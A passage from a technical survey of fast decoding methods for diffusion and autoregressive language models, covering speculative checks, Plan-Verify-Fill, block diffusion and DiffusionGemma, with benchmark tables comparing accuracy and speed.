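| MBPP | 2.58 (2.03×) | 2.74 (2.28×) | 4.81 (3.22×) |

On LLaDA, the threshold was faster than FreeDave, and accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the baseline in all these cases. But on TraDo-4B, a diffusion model that writes blocks of four tokens, a 0.9 threshold lowered MBPP accuracy from 60.4% to 56.0%, while FreeDave scored 60.0%. The combined method scored 57.2%, since it is also subject to the threshold's errors.

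Gao, Ji and colleagues (2025) published nearly the same idea in the same month, in *Self Speculative Decoding for Diffusion Large Language Models*. Their decoder, SSD, also checks a chain of drafts for exact matches, and with a draft of $N$ tokens it can accept up to $N+1$ tokens per pass. Its largest speed-up was 3.46 times, for Dream on MBPP, but the average over four benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.4 times at each model's best draft length. The gain shrinks with longer prompts. On GSM8K, it fell from about 2.4 times with no worked examples in the prompt to 1.5 times with three.

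SSD's drafts most often fail because they fill in the right tokens in the wrong order. On MATH with LLaDA, a draft of four tokens could save at most 80% of the passes, and SSD saved 62.1%. When Gao and colleagues added branches that let neighbouring tokens in the chain swap places, the saving rose to 65.2%, but the batch grew from five versions of the text to eight. Testing the two most likely tokens at every position would take 31 versions. Exact matching rejects some drafts that would have led to the same finished text, but testing enough alternatives to avoid this soon takes more computation than it saves.

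### Plan-Verify-Fill

In *Plan, Verify and Fill*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give up exact reproduction to accept more tokens. Like Fast-dLLM, their decoder, Plan-Verify-Fill (PVF), commits every token with a confidence of at least 0.9. It then looks for uncertain tokens that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

Tokens that the model is almost certain of add little information. On GSM8K, tokens with low to moderate confidence reduced the uncertainty of other positions more. The choice of word also mattered. At similar confidence, "Step", which often appears in worked solutions as "Step 1" and "Step 2", reduced uncertainty more than "The" did.

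Tokens with a confidence of at least 0.9 form the base set, and the text with these tokens filled in is the base branch. The impact set contains the positions still masked in the base branch that reach a confidence of 0.9 once the network processes that branch. The threshold rule would fill these positions next, so PVF uses them to test whether an uncertain token fits.

PVF proposes only tokens from a fixed planning vocabulary. To build it, Li and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 examples for each type of task, without using the correct answers, and measured what happened when they added one uncertain token to the base branch. They scored each trial by its verified information gain,

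$$\mathrm{VIG} = A\cdot\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\big(H_i^{\text{base}} - H_i^{\text{trial}}\big),$$

where $R$ contains the other masked positions in the block and $H_i$ is the entropy at position $i$. The factor $A$ is 1 if the trial leaves the top prediction unchanged at every position in a non-empty impact set, and 0 otherwise. A token entered the vocabulary if the model had proposed it at least 50 times, it had passed at least 90% of its tests and its average gain was at least 0.03.

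During generation, each step works as follows:

1. Form the base branch.
2. Find planning candidates among the remaining masks. The likeliest token must be in the vocabulary, and its confidence must lie within a set band, which is 0.2 to 0.65 on GSM8K.
3. Take up to three of the most confident candidates, and build a trial branch for each by adding it to the base branch.
4. Run the base branch and the trial branches in one batch.
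5. Reject every trial branch that changes a top prediction in the impact set. If the impact set is empty, reject them all.
6. Commit the surviving branch with the highest total confidence at its remaining masks. If none survives, commit the base branch.

If there are no planning candidates, PVF fills from left to right. It takes up to three of the leftmost masks outside the base set, skipping any with confidence below a low limit (0.15 on GSM8K). It builds one branch that fills the first of these masks, one that fills the first two and one that fills all three. Then it commits the longest branch in which the network still predicts the added tokens at their positions.

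### One step with "Step" as the candidate

Suppose a ferry makes 5 crossings a day, and the question is how many it makes in 2 days. The partly written answer is

"▢₁ ▢₂ ▢₃ 5 × 2 ▢₄ ▢₅ ▢₆".

The table gives invented confidences for the likeliest token at each blank.

| Blank | Likeliest token | At the start | Base branch | Trial branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step | 0.45 | 0.45 | Filled |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
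| 3 | : | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | = | 0.97 | Filled | Filled |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 6 | crossings | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Only "=" initially has a confidence of at least 0.9, so it makes up the base set. Once "=" is filled in, the confidence of "10" rises to 0.96, and blank 5 becomes the impact set. If, of the other tokens, only "Step" is in the planning vocabulary, PVF builds a single trial branch containing both "=" and "Step". The network still predicts "10" at blank 5, so PVF commits both tokens.

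In the next step, "1", ":" and "10" are all above 0.9, and PVF can write them together. The threshold rule would have written only "=" in the first step and "10" in the second, leaving the first three blanks empty. If "Step" had changed the prediction at blank 5 to another number, PVF would have rejected "Step" and written only "=".

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would have been riskier. If the solution could also start with "First ,", the decoder might mix the two openings and write "Step ,". PVF avoids this by writing "Step" first and then updating the network's other predictions.

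### Fewer passes, but larger ones

Li and colleagues tested PVF with 512 positions per response and blocks of 64. The table gives accuracy (%), with the average number of passes in brackets. Decoding one token per step always took 512 passes.

| Model and benchmark | One token per step | Threshold 0.9 | PVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 79.46 | 79.62 (89.8) | 79.75 (31.3) |
| LLaDA, MMLU-Pro | 36.80 | 36.20 (80.3) | 36.40 (29.6) |
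| LLaDA, HumanEval | 46.95 | 47.56 (124.3) | 46.66 (70.3) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 41.06 | 40.84 (147.2) | 40.24 (73.6) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 78.00 | 77.71 (75.8) | 79.20 (32.3) |
| Dream, MMLU-Pro | 41.30 | 40.18 (92.2) | 43.30 (35.2) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 60.37 | 59.14 (112.8) | 62.66 (50.9) |
| Dream, MATH | 42.20 | 43.46 (129.8) | 43.66 (64.8) |

Compared with the threshold, PVF kept accuracy about level and cut the number of passes by 43% to 65%. Its higher scores on Dream are weak evidence of better text. FreeDave should reproduce one-token-per-step decoding exactly, yet in the same experiments its score on Dream differed from that baseline by up to 1.9 points. Rounding alone can cause differences of this size.

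A looser threshold would also save passes, so Li and colleagues varied the 0.9 threshold for both methods. With LLaDA, PVF still generally needed fewer passes to reach the same accuracy on all four benchmarks.

Throughput improved less than the number of passes did. The next table compares PVF with the threshold method on LLaDA. The last column divides the first ratio by the second. This assumes that both methods produced answers of similar length and that caching, which was used only in the speed test, didn't change the number of passes.

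| Benchmark | Reduction in passes | Gain in tokens per second | Implied time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.9× | 2.3× | 1.2× |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| HumanEval | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| MATH | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.2× |

Each PVF pass takes longer because it may process four branches. On GSM8K, 31.3 passes with four branches each would process 125 versions of the text, compared with 90 for the threshold method. PVF can therefore do more arithmetic and still finish sooner if the chip has spare capacity. On a busy server, much of this advantage could disappear.

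The ablation on GSM8K with LLaDA shows where the savings come from.

| Method | Passes |
|---|---|
| Threshold only | 89.8 |
| Threshold and planning | 61.5 |
| Threshold and left-to-right fallback | 43.3 |
| Full PVF | 31.3 |

The fallback saves more than planning because it can act at every step, whereas planning needs a suitable candidate. PVF also opens the next block early when few masks remain in the current one. The ablation doesn't measure the effect of opening blocks early separately, so it may account for some of the saving.

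Another experiment tested the planning vocabulary without the check. At each step, the decoder committed one extra token with a confidence below 0.6. Accuracy on HumanEval was 18% to 26% when the decoder chose this token at random and 24% to 31% when it preferred planning tokens. The threshold alone reached 47.6% in the main test. Preferring planning tokens therefore led to better choices, but committing uncertain tokens unchecked still lowered accuracy. In the main tests on HumanEval and MATH, PVF considered only planning candidates with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, just below the threshold.

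### The limits of self-verification

PVF checks whether a token agrees with the model's existing predictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the token correct. If the partly written answer contained a product of the wrong numbers, "Step" would still pass, because it wouldn't change that product. PVF can therefore preserve a mistake throughout an answer.

The planning route is unlikely to garble neighbouring words because it adds only one uncertain token to a group of nearly certain ones. The entropy bound on total correlation excludes the most uncertain token, so it stays low for such a group.

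The fallback is riskier because it can add three uncertain tokens at once. It also tests each token while that token is visible to the network, a weakness that WINO's shadow block avoids. If the fallback drafts "New Angeles", both words are in the network's input when each is tested. FreeDave would apply a stricter test by comparing "Angeles" with the prediction made from "New ▢". PVF's batch also contains that prediction, because one of its branches adds only the first word, but the published rule doesn't use it.

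Few such errors seem to have changed the final answer on GSM8K, since accuracy held up, but the four benchmarks would not detect most garbled wording. The results therefore show that PVF maintains accuracy at higher speed, but they are not evidence that it produces more coherent text than the threshold does.

### A small AR model as the checker

An AR model can check a whole draft in a single pass because its prediction at each position depends only on earlier tokens. That pass gives the probability of every token given those before it. A masked diffusion model has to process a separate version of the text for each token it tests this way.

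*Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (Israel, Van den Broeck and Grover, 2025) uses Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to check drafts from Dream. Its method, adaptive parallel decoding (APD), makes Dream write from left to right. At one token per step, Dream scored 83.2% on GSM8K in this order and 80.4% when it started with the positions of lowest entropy. Left-to-right order also prevents the model from settling on an answer before it has written out its working.

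APD doesn't simply trust the small model, which is weaker than Dream. It combines Dream's marginal $p_D$ with the small model's prediction $\hat p$ to form a target distribution

$$p_T(x) \propto p_D(x)^{R}\;\hat p(x)^{1-R}.$$

A higher $R$ gives Dream more weight. At each position, APD draws one token from $p_D$ and another from $p_T$, using the same random numbers for both. If the distributions are similar, the two tokens usually match. APD accepts Dream's tokens from left to right until the first mismatch, and always accepts the first token so that decoding can't stall.

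Suppose Dream drafts "New" and then gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of 50% each. The small model conditions on "New", so it gives "York" 99.9% and "Angeles" 0.1%. With $R = 0.7$, APD's target distribution gives "Angeles" 11%, so the decoder writes "New Angeles" in 11% of cases instead of 50%. With $R = 0.6$, the rate falls to 6%.

With $R = 0.7$, the decoder accepted an average of 7.6 tokens per step on GSM8K, 6.5 on MATH and 4.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GSM8K, it could accept more than five tokens per step with about 80% accuracy. Israel and colleagues say the method trades off speed against quality.

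Persuasive essays allowed less parallelism, with about three tokens per step in the three published samples. One sample refers to people "who are isolated or isolated". Parallel decoding can cause such repetition, but the sample alone isn't proof that it did so here.

### Keeping the AR distribution exactly

*Mixture of Attentions For Speculative Decoding* (2024) distinguishes approximate checks, which can change the text's distribution, from exact matching and speculative sampling. PVF and APD use approximate checks, while FreeDave and SSD use exact matching. Speculative sampling comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text for a slower AR model, and it preserves the AR model's distribution even when tokens are drawn at random.

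Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the drafter gives to a token and $p(x)$ the probability that the AR model gives to it after reading the tokens before it. The decoder goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft. It then draws a replacement for the rejected token with probability proportional to $\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))$, which favours tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely.

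To see why this works, consider how often the decoder outputs a particular token $x$. It drafts and accepts $x$ with probability $\min(p(x),q(x))$. The total probability of rejection equals the sum of $\max(0,\,p-q)$ over all tokens, because $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1. Replacements therefore produce $x$ with probability $\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))$. Adding the two gives

$$\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

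The diners order white wine with fish 80% of the time and red wine 20%. A drafter without access to the dish gives each wine a probability of 0.5. After "fish", the decoder always accepts "white", but it accepts "red" with probability $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and otherwise replaces it with "white". It therefore writes "red" $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$ of the time, the correct share. If the drafter proposes "Angeles" after "New", the acceptance probability is zero, so the decoder always replaces it with "York".

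With verification, dependence between tokens slows decoding instead of making the text incoherent. The chance of accepting a token is 1 minus the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, or 70% in the wine example. When tokens depend strongly on each other, a draft sampled from their separate marginals is poor, so the decoder rejects more of it.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in Uno, the AR model with added diffusion weights. One pass drafts a block of $B$ tokens. The unchanged AR weights supply the first token, and the AR and diffusion weights together predict the rest. A second pass checks the draft with the AR weights alone. Training freezes the AR weights and adjusts the diffusion weights to reduce the total variation distance, which directly raises the acceptance rate. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the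 diffusion weights added 0.35 billion parameters and took about 32 hours to train on 32 Nvidia H200 chips.

The first token always passes, and the check supplies one more token at the end, either a replacement or a continuation. If each of the other drafted tokens has the same chance $a$ of passing, the average number of tokens per forward pass is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1-a^{B}}{1-a}\right),$$

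where the factor of one half accounts for the two passes. With $B = 4$ the maximum is 2.5. Uno averaged 1.9, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of about three quarters. Longer blocks help only a little, because one rejection discards everything after it. Blocks of 16 raised the average to 2.3.

When Uno has few users, it can use spare capacity to check a tree of alternative drafts instead of a single draft, which raised the average to 2.7. Better rules for checking such trees seem to add little. *Traversal Verification for Speculative Tree Decoding* (2025) reports that its method, which considers the whole tree, accepts 2.2% to 5.7% more tokens at a time than earlier methods.

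The table compares Uno, which has 8 billion parameters, with DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion but uses only 4 billion for each token. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues measured both speeds on one H200.

| | Uno | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per forward pass | 1.9 to 2.7 | 17.6 |
| Tokens per second, one request | 405 | 836 |
| Tokens per second, largest batch | 5,255 | 1,136 |
| GSM8K (%) | 95.4 | 95.1 |
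| AIME 2025 (%) | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 68.4 | 18.7 |

The exact guarantee makes Uno about half as fast as DiffusionGemma for a single user, but Uno is much faster when the server is full. DiffusionGemma's low scores on long tasks don't measure the harm from parallel decoding, because the two models were trained differently. The Qwen3 version of Uno was 2.5 times as fast as its own autoregressive base for one request and 1.6 times as fast with the largest batch.

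*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six open AR models and includes Uno weights for two of them, with 7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters. It reports a speed-up of up to 2.2 times.

Uno's text is exactly as coherent as that of its AR base model. But this decoding method can't fill positions in any order, the ability that made Dream much better than AR models at Sudoku, and it can't revise a token once the AR model has accepted it.

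## Writing in blocks from left to right

Uno checks every token against an AR model, so it has to write strictly from left to right. Block diffusion writes blocks of consecutive tokens from left to right, but the model can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. This method doesn't need an AR model to check its tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the tokens within a block fit together.

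### The chain rule over blocks

Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, start from the chain rule that AR models use and apply it to blocks instead of tokens. If $b_1,\dots,b_K$ are the blocks of a text,

$$p(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(b_k\mid b_1,\dots,b_{k-1}).$$

This factorization is exact, like the token-by-token version. A masked diffusion model then represents each factor. The result is an AR model if each block is one token, and ordinary masked diffusion if a single block covers the whole text.

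The training loss adds up the masked losses of the blocks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t_k}\sum_{i\in S_k}-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid \tilde b_k,\,b_1,\dots,b_{k-1})\Big].$$

Here $\tilde b_k$ is the $k$-th block after masking each of its tokens with probability $t_k$, and $S_k$ is its set of masked positions. Each block has its own noise level $t_k$.

The network needs every block in two forms, damaged when it predicts that block and intact when it predicts later ones. Arriola and colleagues therefore place a damaged and an intact copy of the text side by side in one input. A damaged token can attend to its own damaged block and to the intact blocks before it, but not to the intact copy of its own block, which would reveal the answer. Because the input is longer, training takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary diffusion training. To reduce this, they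 trained on whole texts for the first 850,000 steps and in blocks for the last 150,000.

Generation works as follows:

1. Append a block of masks to the finished text.
2. Run the usual masked diffusion loop on this block, using the stored keys and values of the finished text.
3. When the block is full, run the network on it once more and store its keys and values.
4. Repeat until the model writes an end-of-text token.

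Finished tokens never attend to later ones, so their stored keys and values stay correct and never need recomputing. The length of the text also isn't fixed in advance. A model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens produced samples of up to 9,982 tokens, while an earlier diffusion model, SEDD, could not go beyond 1,024.

### Why smaller blocks score better

The table compares models with 110 million parameters trained on web text. The first column of scores is perplexity on real text, which is an upper bound for the diffusion models. The other two are generative perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large. Lower is better in all three columns.

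| Model | Perplexity | Generated text, 1,024 tokens | Generated text, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, whole text | 22.98 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Blocks of 16 | 22.27 | 33.4 | 31.5 |
| Blocks of 8 | 21.68 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Blocks of 4 | 20.73 | 25.7 | 23.6 |
| AR | 17.54 | 14.1 | 13.2 |

Generation took about one forward pass per token in every case, so clashes between tokens written in the same step can't explain much of the difference. Smaller blocks probably help because their marginals are easier to learn. A masked model has to learn to fill the positions in a block in every order, and a block of 16 tokens allows about 21 trillion orders, compared with 24 for a block of 4.

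Part of the perplexity gap between block diffusion and AR models came from training noise. In theory, block diffusion with blocks of one token has the same loss as an AR model, but in a test on a different dataset its perplexity was 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the AR model. Arriola and colleagues traced this difference to random masking, which hides only half of the tokens on average, so each text provides half as many predictions to learn from. When they masked every token, the perplexity fell to 22.88.

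Training on larger blocks requires a mixture of masking rates, but the network learns little from very low or very high ones. Predicting a single masked token is too easy when the rest of the block is visible, and a fully masked block contains hardly any information to predict from. Limiting the masking rate to between 45% and 95% lowered the perplexity for blocks of 4 tokens from 30.18 to 29.21.

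### Training in blocks and decoding in blocks

LLaDA also writes in blocks, but only during generation. Its training masks tokens anywhere in a text, and during generation the network still processes all the masks in later blocks. Each change in the current block therefore alters the values the network computes for finished text, so Fast-dLLM's cache of those values is only approximate.

In *SDAR*, Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model gains from training in blocks. They trained two models with 2 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, one as an AR model and one as a masked diffusion model on whole texts. They then trained two copies of each on another 100 billion tokens, one copy with its original method and the other in blocks of 16 tokens. All four received the same fine-tuning. The table shows their accuracy (%).

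| Benchmark | AR | AR, converted to blocks | Whole-text diffusion, decoded in blocks | Whole-text diffusion, retrained in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 29.9 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| HumanEval | 42.1 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 39.0 |
| MBPP | 44.4 | 42.9 | 27.2 | 33.5 |
| MMLU | 48.7 | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.5 |

Retraining the diffusion model in blocks nearly doubled its scores on MATH and HumanEval. The block-trained models wrote one token per step, so again the gain didn't come from avoiding clashes. It more likely came from reducing the mismatch between training and generation that PAPL also addresses. A decoder that works in blocks always gives the network complete text on the left and nothing on the right, a pattern that random masking almost never produces in training.

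The block size used in generation also has to suit the one used in training. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (Reda, Kamalu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model trained in blocks of 16. It scored 90.3% on GSM8K with blocks of 8 and 89.8% with blocks of 16, but 61.7% with 32 and 2.2% with 64. Its MMLU score stayed at 78% throughout, presumably because a multiple-choice answer takes only one token. A similar mismatch may have contributed to LLaDA2-flash's collapse on GSM8K with blocks of 128.

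### Converting large AR models

Because AR training is more efficient, Cheng and colleagues recommend training an AR model first and then converting it into a diffusion model. They converted four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens for each, less than a tenth of what Dream needed. For comparison, they gave AR versions of the models the same extra training.

The largest converted model matched or beat its AR counterpart on 10 of 18 benchmarks. (The paper counts 11, apparently because of a sign error on MBPP.) It scored 87.2% on HumanEval, against 84.8% for the AR model, and 91.4% on GSM8K, against 92.7%. However, these models wrote each block of 4 tokens one token at a time. The comparison therefore shows that conversion preserves an AR model's abilities, but it doesn't test whether parallel decoding does.

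Cheng and colleagues tested parallel decoding separately, with blocks of up to 64 tokens and confidence thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters lost accuracy once blocks exceeded 4 tokens, while the two larger ones stayed stable over a much wider range. Larger models also wrote more tokens per pass because they were more often confident. Lowering the threshold didn't always increase speed. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because a poor block makes the model less certain about the blocks after it, so it writes fewer tokens per pass.

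Large blocks are fastest when a chip serves few users. With many simultaneous requests, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 6,600 tokens per second with blocks of 4 but 1,509 with blocks of 64, because the model recomputes the whole block in each pass.

TwoTower uses separate networks for reading finished text and for filling in the current block. Both start as copies of Nemotron-3-Nano, an AR model with 30 billion parameters. The first copy stays unchanged and reads the finished text. Reda and colleagues trained the second copy to fill blocks of 16 tokens. Each of its attention layers reads the stored results of the same layer in the first copy. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system generated text 2.42 times as fast as the original model and kept 98.7% of its average benchmark score, but both copies have to stay in memory.

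After a short training run, two separate networks lost 6% to 11% of the original model's accuracy, while a single network trained for both jobs lost about 27%. SDAR uses a single network successfully, so separate networks are not always necessary.

TwoTower's tests with different training block sizes involved parallel decoding. The first three rows come from an earlier stage of training than the last three, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

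| Block size | General tasks (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Speed relative to AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 69.6 | 63.6 | 75.7 | 2.23× |
| 64 | 72.0 | 66.6 | 79.5 | 2.28× |
| 32 | 72.9 | 68.6 | 80.6 | 2.17× |
| 32, further training | 76.4 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 2.25× |
| 16, further training | 77.1 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 2.02× |
| 8, further training | 77.2 | 73.8 | 86.0 | 1.71× |

Blocks of 128 tokens were only slightly faster than blocks of 32 and clearly less accurate. Reducing the block size below 16 hardly improved quality but lowered speed. Even within a block, TwoTower tended to write earlier positions first.

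### What blocks fix and what they leave

Each new block depends on all the finished text, so a step can lose dependence only within its own block. If the model writes every block in a single step with exact marginals, the factorization error of the whole text is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TC}(b_k\mid b_1,\dots,b_{k-1})\big].$$

A text of 1,024 tokens contains 523,776 pairs of tokens. If the text is split into blocks of 4, only 1,536 of these pairs (0.3%) fall within a block. But these include 768 of the 1,023 pairs of adjacent tokens (75%), and adjacent tokens tend to depend on each other most. With blocks of 256, 99.7% of adjacent pairs fall within a block.

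Blocks can therefore make local coherence worse for a given number of steps. If a model writes the text with ten two-word city names in five blocks of four words, using one step per block, every block contains two complete names. The error is then 10 bits, the same as when the model writes all twenty words at once. Five steps at random positions would give an error of 1.58 bits on average, because they usually separate the two words of a name. So a block model still needs several steps per block and a good rule for choosing tokens within it.

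Writing in blocks mainly improves global coherence. If the working of a calculation fills one block and the answer comes in a later one, the model can't commit to the answer before the working is done. But each block is generated without access to later text and can't be changed once it is finished. If the model writes that there are three reasons and then produces only two in a later block, it can't correct the "three". This would do no harm if the model's predictions were perfect, since the chain rule is exact, but real models make mistakes that can be detected only from later text. AR models have the same weakness, and block diffusion inherits it along with the cache and the open length.

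### Revising the whole draft

Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion In Diffusion*, try to recover the ability to revise. Their method, from Huawei, first writes a complete draft in small blocks and then rewrites part of it with the whole text in view:

1. Write the text in blocks of 4, and record the probability of each token at the moment the model commits it.
2. Turn the tokens with the lowest recorded probabilities back into masks, for example the lowest half.
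3. Treat the whole text as a single block and fill the masks again.

A model trained only on blocks of 4 can't carry out the last step. When Ma and colleagues tried it, rewriting raised the generative perplexity from 27.95 to 31.97. They therefore split 90% of the training examples into blocks of 4 and kept the other 10% as single blocks of 1,024. They started from the 110-million-parameter model that Arriola and colleagues had trained on whole texts, and fine-tuned it for 40,000 steps instead of 150,000.

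| Method | Passes per token | Generative perplexity, 1,024 tokens | Generative perplexity, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 23.6 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| Draft only | 1.0 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| Draft and revision | 1.1 | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| Draft and revision | 1.2 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Draft and revision | 1.5 | 21.9 | 20.6 |
| AR | 1.0 | 14.1 | 13.2 |

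With equal numbers of passes, revision lowered generative perplexity from 25.0 to 21.9, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to the AR model. But each revision pass takes more computation, because it computes all 1,024 positions, while a pass over a block of 4 computes four and takes the rest from the cache. The experiment also doesn't test fast decoding, since the method uses more passes than there are tokens.

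The result depended heavily on which tokens were rewritten. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of selecting half of the draft to rewrite. The draft scored 27.36 before revision.

| Tokens rewritten | Generative perplexity after revision |
|---|---|
| Random | 30.26 |
| Least probable when the model rereads the finished draft | 29.85 |
| Least probable at the time of writing | 21.85 |

They argue that rereading fails because the model is overconfident about text it has already written. WINO's shadow block avoids this problem by hiding each token while it is checked. Rewriting in blocks of 4 or 16 tokens brought no improvement, but blocks of 64 or more helped, and a single block of all 1,024 tokens worked best. Perplexity was lowest when between a quarter and half of the text was rewritten. Replacing nearly all of it made the result worse than the draft, since little remained to guide the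 model.

Ma and colleagues claim better global coherence in their title, but generative perplexity is weak evidence for it. Predictable text scores better on this measure, and the method removes the words that the model found improbable, some of which may be unusual but correct. If revision mainly repaired contradictions between distant parts of a text, it should also help longer texts more. Ma and colleagues write that the advantage widens at 2,048 tokens, but in their figures it shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.2.

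### DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256

DiffusionGemma writes in large blocks of 256 tokens and can change any token until its block is finished. Google DeepMind built it by converting the AR model Gemma 4. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

The same weights do two jobs. With attention limited to earlier tokens, they read the prompt and the finished blocks and store the keys and values. With attention in both directions, they refine the current block, which starts as 256 random tokens. Each pass works as follows:

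1. Predict a distribution for every position.
2. Accept positions in order of increasing entropy, up to the entropy-bounded sampler's limit of 0.1, and draw their tokens.
3. Put new random tokens in all other positions.
4. Stop if the average entropy has fallen below 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous pass. Otherwise repeat, up to a maximum of 48 passes.

The finished block consists of the most likely token at each position. The sampler lowers the temperature from 0.8 towards 0.4 to sharpen the distributions, so that early passes sample more varied tokens and later ones converge. A 256-token block takes about 12 passes on average, plus one to store it in the cache, which gives roughly 20 tokens per pass.

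In its technical report, the DiffusionGemma team acknowledges that an updated token can't take account of the choices made at other positions in the same step, and that this occasionally causes local inconsistencies and grammatical conflicts. DiffusionGemma has two defences besides the freedom to revise. One is the entropy limit. The other is self-conditioning, which feeds the model's previous predictions back into the network. For each position, it computes

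$$z=\mathrm{FFW}(\hat p\,E),$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted distribution, $E$ contains the vector that represents each token of the vocabulary, and FFW is a small network. The product $\hat pE$ is an average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose only two positions are uncertain, and they are equally likely to hold "New York" or "Los Angeles". Each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the entropy limit allows the sampler to accept only the first. It draws "New" and puts a random token such as "teapot" in the second position. In the next pass, the network receives "New teapot", which no longer contains the prediction that the second word was probably "York" or "Angeles". The self-conditioning signal preserves that prediction, and together with "New" it points to "York". The signal can't coordinate two words drawn in the same pass, so the entropy limit is still necessary.

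### Training for fewer passes

The first stage of DiffusionGemma's training teaches the model to restore damaged blocks. After this stage, the model wrote well but needed up to 192 passes per block. When limited to 48 passes, it often began a sound argument and then repeated the same tokens. Repetition is so predictable that the entropy collapsed and triggered the stopping rule, which ended decoding early and made the failures look fast.

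The second stage combines reinforcement learning with distillation. The model acts as its own teacher, writing answers with many passes and little sharpening. Training then both rewards good answers and teaches the model to reach them in fewer passes. As the model's predictions become more certain, the answers it writes as teacher also take fewer passes.

This stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. Answers also became about half as long. As with knowledge distillation in the early translation models, greater certainty should mean fewer clashes, but probably also less variety.

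### Quality against Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time from left to right, which helps separate the effects of retraining from those of diffusion decoding. The table shows accuracy (%) when the models reason before answering. The DiffusionGemma team measured the speeds on one H100 serving a single request. Gemma 4's speed is with speculative decoding; without it, the model writes 204 tokens per second.

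| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| HumanEval | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
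| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

On AIME, 15 of the 19 points lost against Gemma 4 disappear when the same weights generate text from left to right. On LiveCodeBench and Tau2 Retail, most of the loss remains, so it must come from the retraining. The difference between the first two columns is among the best available estimates of how much parallel decoding lowers a recent model's scores, but it doesn't reflect only clashes between tokens. Diffusion also produced shorter answers, averaging about 4,000 tokens against 5,200 from left to right, and longer reasoning tends to raise scores on hard problems.

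Revising a whole block can help when a model must give its answer before the working. The team asked both models, without reasoning first, to compute $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$ and state the result before the explanation. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma's answer was also −1 at first, then −15, but it settled on −25 in its fifth pass because it was refining the answer and the working together in the same block. This is one example, chosen by the team, and it depends on the answer and the working both fitting into 256 tokens.

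A model that can look in both directions does not necessarily use that ability well. Before fine-tuning on Sudoku, DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles and took about 41 passes per block. After fine-tuning, it solved 84.4% of them and took about 11 passes per block.

The team lists several limitations. The model occasionally stutters, repeating a common word as in "the the the", which the team attributes to the small number of passes. Its answers are short, so it misses the gains of longer reasoning. In tasks with images, it sometimes omits the marker that ends its reasoning, which lowers its scores. Each pass also requires far more computation than an AR pass. For a single request, a pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as an AR pass for one token, but with about 32 or more simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 generates more tokens in total.

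### Starting the next block early

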